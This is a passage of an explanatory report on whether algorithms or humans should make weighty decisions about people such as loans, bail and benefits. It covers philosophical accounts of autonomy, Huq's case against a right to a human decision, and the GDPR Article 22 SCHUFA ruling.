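# Should algorithmic systems make important decisions about people?

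## What is being asked, and the two kinds of answer

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of software to score, rank or make decisions about people. Banks use it to grant loans, employers to screen applicants, courts to estimate who can safely leave jail before trial, hospitals to rank patients for organ transplants, and governments to pay or stop benefits. Algorithmic systems range from fixed formulas that add up points to language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can read a case file and draft a ruling. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether humans must make some of these decisions themselves. Much of the dispute concerns accuracy and bias, which researchers can measure, but some of it would remain even if the systems were accurate and unbiased.

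Suppose a woman asks her bank for a loan to replace the van she works from. A loan officer looks at her income, her debts and a payment she missed two years ago, and turns her down. Now suppose a statistical model processes the same facts instead and puts her risk of default above the bank's limit, and the bank sends her the same letter with the same reasons. She is refused the loan either way, so does it matter to her whether a person or a model made the decision? One reply is that it does, because with the model nobody judged her, she had nobody to persuade, and nobody in particular will answer for the refusal. Another is that it doesn't, because she came for a loan, and having an officer look at her file for four minutes was of no use to her.

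### Who decides about whom

An important decision, in this report, is one that another party makes about a person and that strongly affects that person's liberty, health, income or prospects. The loan is an example. The woman is the decision subject, and the decision-maker is the official, professional or system whose output determines the outcome. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* grades how weighty such decisions are by scoring a planned system on its likely effects on rights, health and economic interests, among other things, and on how long the effects last and whether anyone can reverse them.

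In all these cases somebody else makes the decision. The woman did not choose the outcome when the officer decided, so using a model instead removes the officer's choice, not hers. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) reports that many people feel they are losing control over key life decisions as machines take them on. The feeling may be real, but in a bank or a courtroom they never had most of that control. An argument based on the decision subject's autonomy therefore has to explain what autonomy is valuable for, and philosophers give different accounts of that.

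### How much of the decision a human makes

"Human" and "automated" are the ends of a scale. For the loan it has roughly four steps:

- A human alone. The officer reads the file and decides.
- A human with a score. The officer sees the model's estimate of her risk next to the file, and still decides.
- A system with human review. The model makes or drafts the decision, and a person checks it before or after it takes effect.
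- A system alone. The model's output goes straight to the applicant.

A human decision that departs from the system's recommendation is an override.

Human review can become very cursory. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes Nevada's plan to have an AI tool read the hearing transcripts and evidence in contested unemployment claims and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify each one. A human referee would then review the recommendation and sign it if they agreed. If they disagreed, they would revise it, and the state's employment department would investigate the discrepancy. The aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human would sign every ruling, but five minutes is little time to form an independent view of a hearing, and only disagreement would trigger an investigation.

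In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) say a human is "in the loop" if a machine does the initial sorting and a person has meaningful discretion over what happens in particular cases, up to and including overriding the machine. The programmers who built the system do not count. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also distinguish having a human in the loop from only appearing to have one. If a reviewer signs whatever the system produces, the human is in the loop only in appearance, and the decision belongs with those a system makes alone.

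Official rules tend to require more human involvement as the stakes rise. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts federal systems into four levels of impact. At the lower two, where the effects are brief or probably reversible, a system may decide without direct human involvement. At the upper two, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse, humans must intervene at specific points and make the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* adds that the rules apply whenever a system supports a decision at any point, even if an officer makes the final decision.

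In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) points to significant evidence that automation works in high-stakes fields, including health care, transport and public administration, and finds it puzzling that lawmakers call more insistently for a human as the stakes rise. If only results mattered, one would expect the demand for a human to depend on the evidence about who decides better in each field. The pattern makes more sense if lawmakers are protecting something besides results, or if they simply trust people more where nobody can undo a mistake.

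### Three legal forms

A reservation for humans is a legal or moral rule that a human must make a given kind of decision. *The right to human decision*, a survey of law and ethics, lists endorsements of such a right by the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay. Many governments have put the right in ethics guidelines, which a person cannot enforce in court. The survey distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human, a right to opt out of decisions by machines, and a ban on machines making a given kind of decision.

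Under a right to contest, a machine makes the decision and the person affected can then ask a human to review it. One example is the Online Privacy Act, a bill that two members of the United States Congress introduced in 2019. Huq cites its provision for people to request human review of automated decisions that carry significant privacy harms. Under an opt-out, the person asks before the decision is made for a human to make it instead of a machine. The White House proposed an opt-out in 2022, though only "where appropriate", as the legal scholar Cary Coglianese notes in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. Huq reads the European Union's data protection rule on automated decisions as another opt-out.

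Bans on algorithmic decisions are older than the widespread use of machine learning. In 1978 France barred judges from using automatic personality profiling as the basis for any decision that appraises a person's conduct. Italy now prohibits AI-driven judicial decisions but its courts use AI for auxiliary work, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas*.

The three forms differ in what they require of the woman. With a right to contest, she must suspect a mistake and complain after the refusal. With an opt-out, she must know in advance that a machine will decide, and guess whether a human would treat her better. A ban requires nothing of her, but it is the only one of the three that imposes a human decision whatever she wants. She cannot choose the model even if she would prefer it, perhaps because she expects the officer to dislike her accent. Coglianese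 thinks substantial parts of the public might well prefer automated government, especially where the human alternative is perfunctory or takes years.

### The two answers

The anthropocentric answer is that humans must make some important decisions about people, even if a machine's results would be as good or better. Machines may still advise. Engin, Gordon and colleagues defend a version of this answer for governments in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026). They write that certain governing decisions "cannot be legitimately delegated to algorithmic systems, regardless of technical capability". They mean decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences or call for moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. Their reason is accountability, which requires that the decision be the responsibility of somebody whom others can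 sanction, remove or overrule. They leave open whether humans judge better. For an individual decision of this kind, they hold that a human must take part in making it and that reviewing the output afterwards is not enough.

Engin and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that a system's decisions are human decisions if humans wrote its rules. They reply that the cases at issue are exactly those that rules written beforehand don't cover. The second is that another AI could oversee the system. They reply that this lengthens the chain of authority, which still doesn't end in a person. The third, which they consider the strongest, is that a well-designed system can be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect and contest. They agree, but reply that these gains improve what the system does without changing who is accountable for it.

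That last reply matters because people value accountability for different reasons. Someone who values it because it keeps decisions good will think they have conceded the point, but someone who thinks a person is entitled to a human being she can hold responsible, whether or not the decision is good, will think they have conceded nothing.

Their principle concerns governing authority, so it does not obviously apply to a private bank's loan decisions. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) is wider in scope and opposes leaving fields including credit approval, healthcare, employment and criminal justice entirely to automated systems. It is also weaker, because it asks that humans keep "final say or review", and a right to contest a decision might satisfy that.

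The non-anthropocentric answer is that nothing in principle favours a human decision-maker, so the choice depends on results for the people affected. Huq finds that a general right to a human decision is not justified by accuracy, the subject's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for reasoned and individual treatment, or wider social effects. Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", a term that covers due process, privacy and equality as well as accuracy. Coglianese more simply proposes a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them, and expects that people may one day claim a right to a machine's decision.

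Huq would keep machines out of decisions that involve morally charged judgments, and out of any field where there is nothing measurable to predict. These limits are based on what machines could do in 2020, so they can move as machines improve. Engin and colleagues also draw a limit, but theirs cannot move, however much machines improve.

Measuring results includes counting two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a case that a test wrongly flags, such as an applicant whom the bank marks as a likely defaulter but who would have repaid. A false negative is a case that the test misses, such as an applicant whom the bank passes as safe but who then defaults. Coglianese holds that AI tools often make fewer of both than most human decision-makers, except in one-off circumstances and fundamental value choices. This claim is about totals and may not hold in a given field.

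### What "anthropocentric" means here

In environmental ethics, anthropocentrism is usually the view that only human interests matter morally, so animals and rivers count only as far as they affect people. The philosopher Battaglia, in *A Tale of Two Anthropocentric Abstractions* (2026), starts from that definition and compares it with European AI ethics, which puts human values, rights and responsibilities at the centre. Legislators can use the word approvingly, as Italy's AI law does in Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), which promotes the use of AI "in una dimensione antropocentrica".

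Here "anthropocentric" concerns only who must decide. A person can be anthropocentric in this sense and not in the other. Cecez-Kecmanovic, whose abstract appears in Ethical Psychology's *Ethics in the world of automated algorithmic decision-making* (2025), rejects humanist ethics in favour of a "posthumanist" ethics of relations, but still calls automated decision-making in complex social processes dangerous. Someone who cares only about humans could let a model decide every loan application because they think it treats humans better.

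Preferring humans because today's systems are poor is also not anthropocentric in this sense. Huq retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil in which an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas. She could not get federal housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into the result and found the error. The case is a good argument for human review, but it is an argument from results, which both sides can accept.

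Results can also favor an algorithm over human judgment. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and dropped a machine-learning tool that was highly effective at finding defective water pipes. It went back to human judgment, which had a far lower hit rate.

When a rule reserves a decision for humans even though a system would decide better, people suffer extra wrong decisions. This report calls these extra errors the loss from the reservation. Suppose a bank's officers refuse 60 of every 1,000 applicants who would have repaid, and its model would refuse 40. A rule that officers must decide then denies loans to 20 more of every 1,000 such applicants.

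### The same-outcome comparison

The same-outcome comparison tests whether anything besides results is at stake by fixing the result, changing only who decides, and checking whether any objection remains. The woman's two refusals are a rough version of it, because the officer and the model might agree about her but disagree about thousands of others, in which case her odds of a correct answer differed between them. In a stricter comparison, both deciders have the same error rates, for her and for people like her, and she gets the same wait, the same chance to correct her file and the same explanation from each.

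The explanation is the difficult item on that list. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) holds that giving reasons respects both the autonomy of the person the decision is about and the agency of the human decision-maker, who as an autonomous person needs reasons for acting. Even if a model prints the officer's reasons word for word, one may doubt that it decided for those reasons. But the paper also describes reason-giving in law as mainly a way to limit human discretion. If that is its main purpose, the woman may lose little when there is no human discretion to limit.

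The strict comparison assumes that the machine decides as well as a human, so any objection that survives it must be about who or what makes the decision. Such an objection gives the anthropocentric answer only limited support, because the comparison doesn't cover cases where the machine is better. In those cases, anyone who wants to reserve the decision for humans must also say how many more wrongful refusals they would accept to have a human decide. Someone could feel that something is missing when a model refuses a loan and still think that 20 wrongly refused loans matter more.

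The surviving objection may not require a human, either. A moral agent is a being that can grasp moral reasons, act on them and bear responsibility for what it does. If the woman lacks someone who can answer for the refusal, any moral agent could fill that role. Humans are given it because they are the only beings anyone is sure are moral agents. Battaglia describes a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza that does not require a responsible agent to be human. It bases responsibility on control, which means that the agent acts from a mechanism that is its own and that responds to reasons.

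Engin and colleagues call authorisation "structurally a human relationship", which would exclude even a machine that was a moral agent. Much of their case depends on this claim, but they cite other writers for it and offer little argument of their own. Without it, their demand for accountability supports reserving decisions for moral agents, which would not exclude a machine that became one.

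## Two accounts of why autonomy matters

People who worry about machines making decisions often say that human autonomy is under threat, and they tend to mean two things at once. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, puts both into a single definition. The first is that humans delegate key decisions to AI systems, and the second is that people end up "losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life trajectory". Either can happen without the other. A model may approve the woman's loan for her van, and she may carry on with the work she chose, or a loan officer may turn her down and she may lose the business.

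The agency account is that autonomy is valuable because humans themselves judge, choose and answer for what they do. The outcome account is that autonomy is valuable because it secures a life with real options, little interference and the means to pursue one's own aims. Someone who holds the agency account may object to delegating decisions to algorithms in itself, while someone who holds the outcome account objects only if delegation makes people's lives worse.

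### The agency account

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek words for self and rule, and the agency account owes most to Immanuel Kant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* defines moral autonomy as the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself. For Kant, a person who acts morally follows a rule that she could also will as a law for everybody, so she both makes the law and obeys it. Rousseau had written of moral freedom before Kant, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, he mainly wanted to know how people could stay free in a society where they depend on others who may dominate them. Rousseau's concern is closer to the position of someone waiting for a bank's decision.

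The philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) have applied this tradition to algorithmic systems at book length. *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them* borrows an argument from Christine Korsgaard for why one person's autonomy should matter to another. Each of us treats our own capacity to decide what matters as a source of value. If that capacity is valuable, and not merely because it is mine, then it is just as valuable in other people. The work adds John Rawls's question of what terms of cooperation people would accept if they did not know their place in society, and T. M. Scanlon's view that people should follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

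They use these to build the Reasonable Endorsement Test, under which an action is permissible only if it fits principles that everyone subject to it could reasonably endorse. For an algorithmic system, they consider how reliable it is, whether it evaluates people on matters they are responsible for, how much is at stake, and whether it burdens some people more than others without good reason.

Their main example is IMPACT, which Washington, DC used to assess its schoolteachers. The city fired roughly the bottom 2 percent of teachers by score in 2010 and roughly 5 percent in 2011. Much of each score came from a statistical estimate of how much the teacher had raised pupils' annual test results. The estimate was unreliable, because studies attribute only about 1 to 14 percent of the variation in test scores to teachers, according to the American Statistical Association. It also held teachers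 responsible for the effects of their pupils' poverty. Teachers' jobs depended on the estimate, and it plausibly hurt minority teachers more because they tended to work in the poorest parts of the city. Rubel and colleagues conclude that teachers could not reasonably endorse IMPACT.

Rubel and colleagues' test sets the same conditions for human and machine decision-makers. If a head teacher had fired people because of those test results, the same objections would apply. A reliable system that judged teachers only on what they control, and spread its burdens fairly, could meet those conditions. So although Rubel and colleagues start from Kant, their test does not lead to the anthropocentric answer.

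Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, come nearer to an objection that holds even when the outcome is the same. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose workings were secret. They accept that Loomis might have received the same sentence without the score. They still think the court wronged him, because he could not understand how the program had assessed him or use that understanding to argue his case. But a human judge passed the sentence, and the complaint is about secrecy, so it would also apply to a confidential file written by a probation officer.

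In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) gives a reason to want a human decision-maker even when the machine does better. Tasioulas opposes the view, common among computer scientists and economists, that ethics consists in satisfying as many preferences as possible. He argues instead that there are many values and no single scale for them, that the way people reach a result matters as well as the result, and that taking part is central to a good life.

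One of Tasioulas's arguments starts from choices that have no best answer. A person deciding between teaching and surgery may find that neither is better overall, and by choosing she develops her tastes and character. This is a good reason for her to choose her own career, but a weaker reason for a human judge to decide her bail, because the judge would be the one developing character. Tasioulas grants that public decisions also need consistency, but leaves open how much weight it should get.

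The other argument applies even if every question has one right answer. In cancer diagnosis, accuracy may be all that matters, and a patient can be largely indifferent to whether a doctor or a program makes the diagnosis. To Tasioulas, criminal sentencing seems different. Even if a robot judge were less biased than a human one, there would be no reciprocity among fellow citizens. A machine doesn't share in human solidarity, and nobody can hold it accountable as they could a human judge. This argument does favour a human decision-maker, but it rests largely on an intuition about two cases, and Tasioulas says little to persuade a reader who doesn't share it.

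### Whose agency?

Noema's *The Right To Be Free From Automation* links freedom from automation to "our ability to make decisions for ourselves" and applies this to automated decision-making. The phrase fits a driver who lets an app choose the route, but not someone applying for a loan, because the lender makes that decision with or without automation. Anyone who claims that automation reduces agency therefore has to specify whose agency it reduces.

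The autonomy at stake may be the decision-maker's. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, study how decision-support systems affect domain-specific autonomy, a person's capacity for self-governed action within a field of skill or expertise. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that operators who defer too readily to a system give up some of their own agency and fail in a duty to use human judgment when the stakes are high. On either paper's view, when a loan officer spends the day clicking "confirm", it is the officer who loses something. A bank could owe its staff more interesting work without owing the applicant a decision by one of them. If the officer's duty to use judgment is owed to the applicant, her claim to it needs a justification.

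Companies also fail to distinguish between these parties. *Unmitigated?* quotes both IBM and Salesforce under the heading of lost autonomy. IBM writes about individuals' ability to think critically and make choices, while Salesforce writes about emails that an AI might send without a sales manager's approval. Salesforce's concern is the manager's control, not the customer who gets the email.

A political community can have agency too. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, examines an argument for replacing parliaments with legislatures that each handle a single issue. Slater says the argument, if it worked, would also support decisions by advanced AI, but that it leaves out authorisation. A society's autonomy requires that the society itself authorise certain decisions. Tasioulas likewise values voting partly because it affirms citizens as free and equal, whether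 or not it produces better policy. This kind of agency is a reason for humans to make the laws. It matters less for individual loan decisions, because a parliament that passes a law allowing banks to use models has authorised their use.

### The outcome account

The outcome account takes its idea of autonomy from the philosopher Joseph Raz, whose *The morality of freedom* (1986) set out a theory of political liberty that does not start from rights or equality. Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, list the three conditions that Raz thinks a person needs for autonomy: suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, which means roughly that other people do not coerce or manipulate her. Someone with a sound mind but no worthwhile options can still make choices, but those choices will not make her life her own.

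Davradou and Wood argue that if autonomy needs an adequate range of options, society has a reason to conserve the environment. The same reasoning lets us judge decision procedures by the options and freedom they leave people. In the earlier loan example, using the model lets 20 more creditworthy applicants in every 1,000 buy a van, open a shop or move house.

Applying Raz to automated decisions is a reconstruction, and none of the authors discussed here defends the outcome account as a whole. Its idea of autonomy comes from Raz, while Huq and Coglianese judge decision procedures by results without relying on him. Huq distrusts words such as "autonomy" and "dignity" unless a fuller theory gives them content, and cites a survey that found Supreme Court justices using "dignity" in five different senses.

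Raz also cares about more than results in the narrow sense. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* holds that his account is deeply relational, perhaps more than other readers have noticed, because of what he says about coercion. A faithful version of the outcome account must therefore count interference as a bad outcome. A bank's system that raised repayment rates by manipulating borrowers would fail this standard even if the borrowers repaid on time and were content.

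Philosophers also disagree about which options count. Raz thinks autonomy has value only when people use it in pursuit of the good, but *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds this too strong. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall argues that some people lack an adequate range of options unless they have access to some that are immoral in some respects. Wall also prefers to ask which set of options is best for a person, not merely which is adequate, and sees no plausible case for providing everyone with even an adequate range. Measuring how well a decision procedure serves people's autonomy requires taking a position on some of these questions.

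### Does the machine take anything from the applicant?

The main argument against the agency account, as it applies to people like the loan applicant, has four steps:

1. A person exercises agency through her own choices and acts.
2. When a loan officer decides, the choice is the officer's and not the applicant's.
3. If a model replaces the officer and nothing else changes, the applicant can do everything she could do before. She can apply, correct her file, add a letter, complain, or try another bank.
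4. So the replacement does not by itself reduce her agency.

In practice the third step is often false. An officer might tell an applicant that paying off one card would change the decision. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* argues that an opaque algorithm can hide from people how they could affect its result, and the applicant then has fewer options. But the remedy is a useful explanation, which somebody who cares only about her options would also want her to have.

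Defenders of the agency account can also reply to the first step that a person's agency depends partly on how others treat her. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, hold that autonomy consists partly of respect from others, alongside a person's capacities, her self-respect and her actual exercise of choice. They also hold that AI systems cannot literally respect or disrespect anyone. Together, these claims suggest that the applicant loses something when the bank removes the one person who was answerable to her as an equal. But Laitinen and Sahlgren place duties on the people who design and use a system, and those people can still treat her well or badly through it. The reply therefore works only if the respect has to come from whoever decides her case, and an officer who spends four minutes on her file may not show her much respect.

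Another reply is that people value taking part. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of how people want AI agents to help them in everyday life and at work, offers evidence for this. Participants' preferences depended on trust, financial benefit, and how much they valued doing the activities themselves. But these were their own activities, whereas a loan applicant's part in the decision is to make her case. A human decision-maker adds to that only by listening better than a machine does. The applicant takes no part if the form leaves no room for comment, whether an officer or a model reads it. She may take more part than before if a language model can read her letter and ask her about a missed payment.

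The last reply is based on shared self-rule. Citizens of a free society take turns governing and being governed, so a person whom a jury convicts today might have sat on one last year. A machine is never subject to the decisions it makes. This seems to be part of what Tasioulas means by reciprocity, and the argument works well for juries and perhaps for judges. It works badly for banks, because nobody elected the loan officer and the officer will never have to ask the applicant for credit.

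The argument therefore refutes the common complaint that automation takes the decision away from the person it concerns, but not a narrower claim about the relationship between that person and whoever decides. The narrower claim is most plausible where officials act in the name of all citizens.

### How much a human decision is worth

This report introduces a small model, which none of the authors uses, to make these positions easier to compare. Let G be the gain in outcomes from having a system decide instead of a human, and let R be the weight, in the same units, that someone gives to having a human decide. The rule is to use the system when G is greater than R.

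R is zero on the outcome account, has some finite value on a moderate anthropocentric view, and has no limit on a strict one. In the loan example, G is 20, the number of wrongful refusals the model avoids for every 1,000 applicants who would have repaid.

| View | R | Officers wrongly refuse 60, model 40 | Officers and model both wrongly refuse 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome account | 0 | Model | No preference |
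| Moderate anthropocentric view | 15 | Model | Officers |
| Moderate anthropocentric view | 30 | Officers | Officers |
| Strict anthropocentric view | Unlimited | Officers | Officers |

If the officers make fewer mistakes than the model, G is negative and all four prefer the officers.

The right-hand column is the same-outcome comparison, which identifies people for whom R is zero but cannot show how large R is for everyone else. Few defenders of human decisions give a number. Saying that humans should decide unless the machine is "much" better does not tell the twentieth wrongly refused applicant how much better it would have to be.

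Engin and colleagues rule out delegating certain governing decisions whatever machines can do, which commits them to an unlimited R for those decisions. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that where life or liberty is at stake, a non-human decision can be an injustice even when it is the right one, which implies that R is at least very high. Tasioulas appears to put R near zero for a cancer diagnosis and well above zero for a prison sentence. Varying R by field is probably the most natural form of the moderate view.

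The model assumes that the value of a human decision and the value of avoiding a mistake can be measured on one scale, but Tasioulas denies that values generally work like that. If he is right, R is a vague range, and the rule is clear only when G is very large or very small. R could also be negative, because some people would rather not have a human judge them.

### Huq's case against a general right

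That last possibility matters to Huq, whose article in effect argues that no positive R holds in all cases. Huq considers four grounds for a right to a human decision.

The first ground for the right is accuracy. American courts assess accuracy across a whole procedure, which satisfies the Constitution if it keeps errors across all cases to an acceptable level. Basing the right on accuracy would therefore require showing that humans make fewer mistakes overall, and Huq thinks the evidence generally favours machines for tasks that both can do. A machine's mistakes may fall more heavily on one race or sex, which Huq regards as a serious problem of equality, but human decision-makers can produce the same disparity while making more mistakes in total.

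The next ground is the affected person's interest in taking part for its own sake. Huq looks for such an interest in the right of American criminal defendants to choose their own lawyer. Most defendants use that right to have somebody else speak for them, so in his view the law protects the choice of a representative more than personal participation. He also doubts that a human decision-maker shows more respect than a machine. A welfare claimant who goes before an official has her failings aired to "a powerful stranger", who may dislike her, and a machine would spare her that. She might hope for mercy from the official, but nobody has a right to mercy. Huq suggests that the remaining interest may be little more than an aesthetic preference about how one deals with the state.

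The person may also have facts that only a human reviewer would bring out, as in Catherine Taylor's case. Huq replies that human reviewers also overturn correct decisions. The people who appeal will often be those with money, education or nerve, whether or not the machine's decision was wrong. He imagines undeserving "Elizabeth Taylors" appealing alongside the honest Catherine Taylors, and a reviewer can't easily tell them apart. When the reviewer guesses wrong, a benefit goes to someone who doesn't qualify, or a dangerous defendant leaves jail. In many fields, the law also fixes in advance which facts are relevant, as a speed limit does, so an unexpected fact changes nothing. And if a system does overlook something relevant, Huq thinks it is better to correct the system for everyone than one case at a time.

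Huq is furthest from the agency account when he says the pertinent question about Taylor is whether a flawed system classified her, not whether it made an error in her case. Someone who follows Scanlon would want a justification that can be given to Taylor herself, and the housing agency's low error rate is little comfort to her. Huq could answer that he has one, since any other procedure would fail more people like her. That is a fair answer if the figures support it, but it does not explain why she should have to wait while engineers repair the system.

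Huq's third ground is that the state owes people decisions that come with reasons and attention to the individual. He points out that police stop people in the street without giving reasons, and the Supreme Court declines to hear appeals without giving them either. With an algorithm, people supply the reasons earlier, when they choose its goals and data.

Huq discusses individual treatment using the example of a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because of the odds, while a friend walking past believes it because she sees it. If the screen was not in fact blue, the owner was unlucky, but the friend's eyesight may be faulty, because what she saw should have depended on the screen's actual color. Huq accepts that evidence like the friend's matters when the state punishes past conduct to deter others, since people have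 no reason to behave well if punishment does not depend on what they do. But most government uses of machine learning predict the future, and deterrence is the state's interest, not that of the person complaining.

The fourth ground concerns society at large. Cheap machine decisions may encourage the state to do more of what it should do sparingly, such as killing with drones. Officials may trust machines too much, power may shift to whoever holds the data, and law may stop developing through cases. Huq shares several of these worries but thinks an individual right is a poor remedy because it depends on scattered people choosing to use it. Regular audits, or breaking up concentrations of power, would address the causes more directly.

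Huq's alternative is a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the ordinary standards of its industry. He leaves open what it would take for an algorithm to satisfy due process, privacy and equality, and calls the proposal tentative.

Coglianese, writing in The Regulatory Review, endorses nearly all of this and calls it the most significant systematic treatment of the subject. He treats human judgment as another kind of algorithm, so for him the question is always which kind works better. As evidence that people don't always mind the absence of a human, he cites eBay's fully automated tool for disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who have used it are apparently more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. These disputes are very different from criminal sentencing, but they are closer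 to many of the small claims that public agencies handle.

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) reaches Huq's conclusion from a different starting point, and also finds that the right has failed on every ground offered for it, from accuracy to dignity. But Adam-Prassl still values human agency and wants the law to replace the right with other ways of fostering agency, through human involvement before and after the automated decision and human oversight of the whole process.

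Huq's case has two gaps. First, he asks whether any ground supports a general right, but he concedes that human decisions may be worth keeping in particular settings, and a moderate anthropocentric view needs only that. Second, he admits in a footnote that he may not have a complete response to the claim that the state earns its citizens' allegiance by letting them take part in decisions as responsible equals. He says only that he does not find the claim compelling. This is the reply from shared self-rule, which was the strongest reply in the previous argument.

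### Objections to the outcome account

A person could be perfectly content and have no say in anything. Tasioulas, for example, imagines a government that puts a happiness drug in the water supply. In *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) describe Bari, who has little money and lives in an isolated community that expects her to cook, care for relatives and obey her husband. She can decide how to do these things, and she may have come to like her life. They say she has local autonomy, which is autonomy over particular decisions, but lacks global autonomy, which is autonomy over the course of her life.

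Both cases are a problem for anyone who measures outcomes by satisfaction, but not for anyone who follows Raz. Bari has few options however she feels about them, and the drug doesn't give anyone new options.

A person with plenty of options and no say is a harder case. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) predicts that people will hand over more decisions as AI improves, and argues that it would make sense to become the "slave" of a vastly more intelligent system. One of its examples is dating apps that pick users' matches, a choice people could make for themselves. But AI systems could also place a man in a school, a job and a flat, each better than any official would have chosen, without anyone ever asking him. Under the outcome account, he has no complaint if he can turn the placements down. If he can't, he lacks independence, and Raz would object.

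Many people will feel that someone should have asked him, even if his answer would have changed nothing. Only the agency account can accommodate that thought. But officials who placed him equally well without asking would have wronged him in the same way, so having a human make the decision does not guarantee him the say he needs.

Another worry is that the outcome account permits paternalism. If better results are what count, it seems that a system could also make people's own choices for them, and refuse the woman her loan because she would be happier in paid employment. Rubel and colleagues explain that this is wrong because it substitutes someone else's agency for hers out of distrust in her judgment. Raz's condition of independence again rules out the crude form of such paternalism. Moreover, the outcome account is a way to choose between the officer and the model when the decision was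 never hers, and it doesn't entitle either of them to take over decisions that belong to her.

A subtler paternalism is harder to avoid. Suppose an applicant knows that the officers make more mistakes than the model but still wants an officer to decide. Insisting on the model for her own good overrules her about her own interests. A ban on models likewise overrules an applicant who would prefer one. If the extra mistakes mainly harm the person choosing, an account that values her freedom should let her choose. It need not let her choose when the mistakes harm other people, as when a judge releases a dangerous defendant.

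The strongest objection concerns who chooses the measure of a good outcome. Tasioulas notes that corporate, bureaucratic and political elites mostly choose the values built into AI systems, with little democratic control. Tasioulas also criticises scholars who treat bail as a prediction of whether the accused will flee or reoffend, which leaves out the gravity of the charge and the effect of detention on the accused's dependants. A system can perform very well on a measure that omits much of what matters, such as the test scores used in Washington.

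The choice of measure can reverse the answer even when R is zero. Suppose that the bank's model still makes 20 fewer wrongful refusals but, from the same pool of applicants, also approves ten more people who go on to default. If a default is as bad as a wrongful refusal, G is 10 and the model should decide. If a default is three times as bad, G is minus 10 and the officers should decide. Left to itself, the bank will choose the weights that suit its profits, while the applicant might care more about whether people like her can start a business. Improving the model's predictions won't settle which weights are right. Lawmakers and the public therefore have a reason to want control of the measure, but much less reason to care whether an officer or a model applies it.

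## Loans: the European right not to be judged by a machine alone

In the European Union, the woman who wants to replace her van has some legal protection against being refused a loan by a model alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

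### How Article 22 works

A bank may still let a model decide alone in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the applicant.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the applicant's rights.
- The applicant has explicitly consented.

If the bank relies on the contract or on consent to justify an automated decision, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. A national law that authorises automated decisions must provide the same rights. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

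In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Article 22 lays down a "prohibition in principle", which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. Huq had earlier read the article as an opt-out. Under the court's reading, the bank needs one of the three grounds before it runs the model. If it has one, the ban no longer applies, but the applicant has a right to contest the result.

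How strictly this rule limits banks depends mostly on how "necessary" is read. Loan officers made these decisions long before models existed, so an automated decision is hardly ever necessary for a loan contract if the word is read narrowly, but a broad reading covers any bank that promises thousands of people a day an answer in minutes.

### When the score is the decision

In consumer lending, a credit agency often calculates a score and a bank uses it to decide whether to lend. The bank can then point to an employee who made the decision, and the agency can say that it decided nothing.

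A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision. According to the case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, a bank employee had made the final decision to refuse her.

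The CJEU answered that calculating the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court thought the word broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low, so the score significantly affected applicants.

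The Court also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the bank might have to explain the score without knowing how it was produced, while the agency that produced it would not have to explain it.

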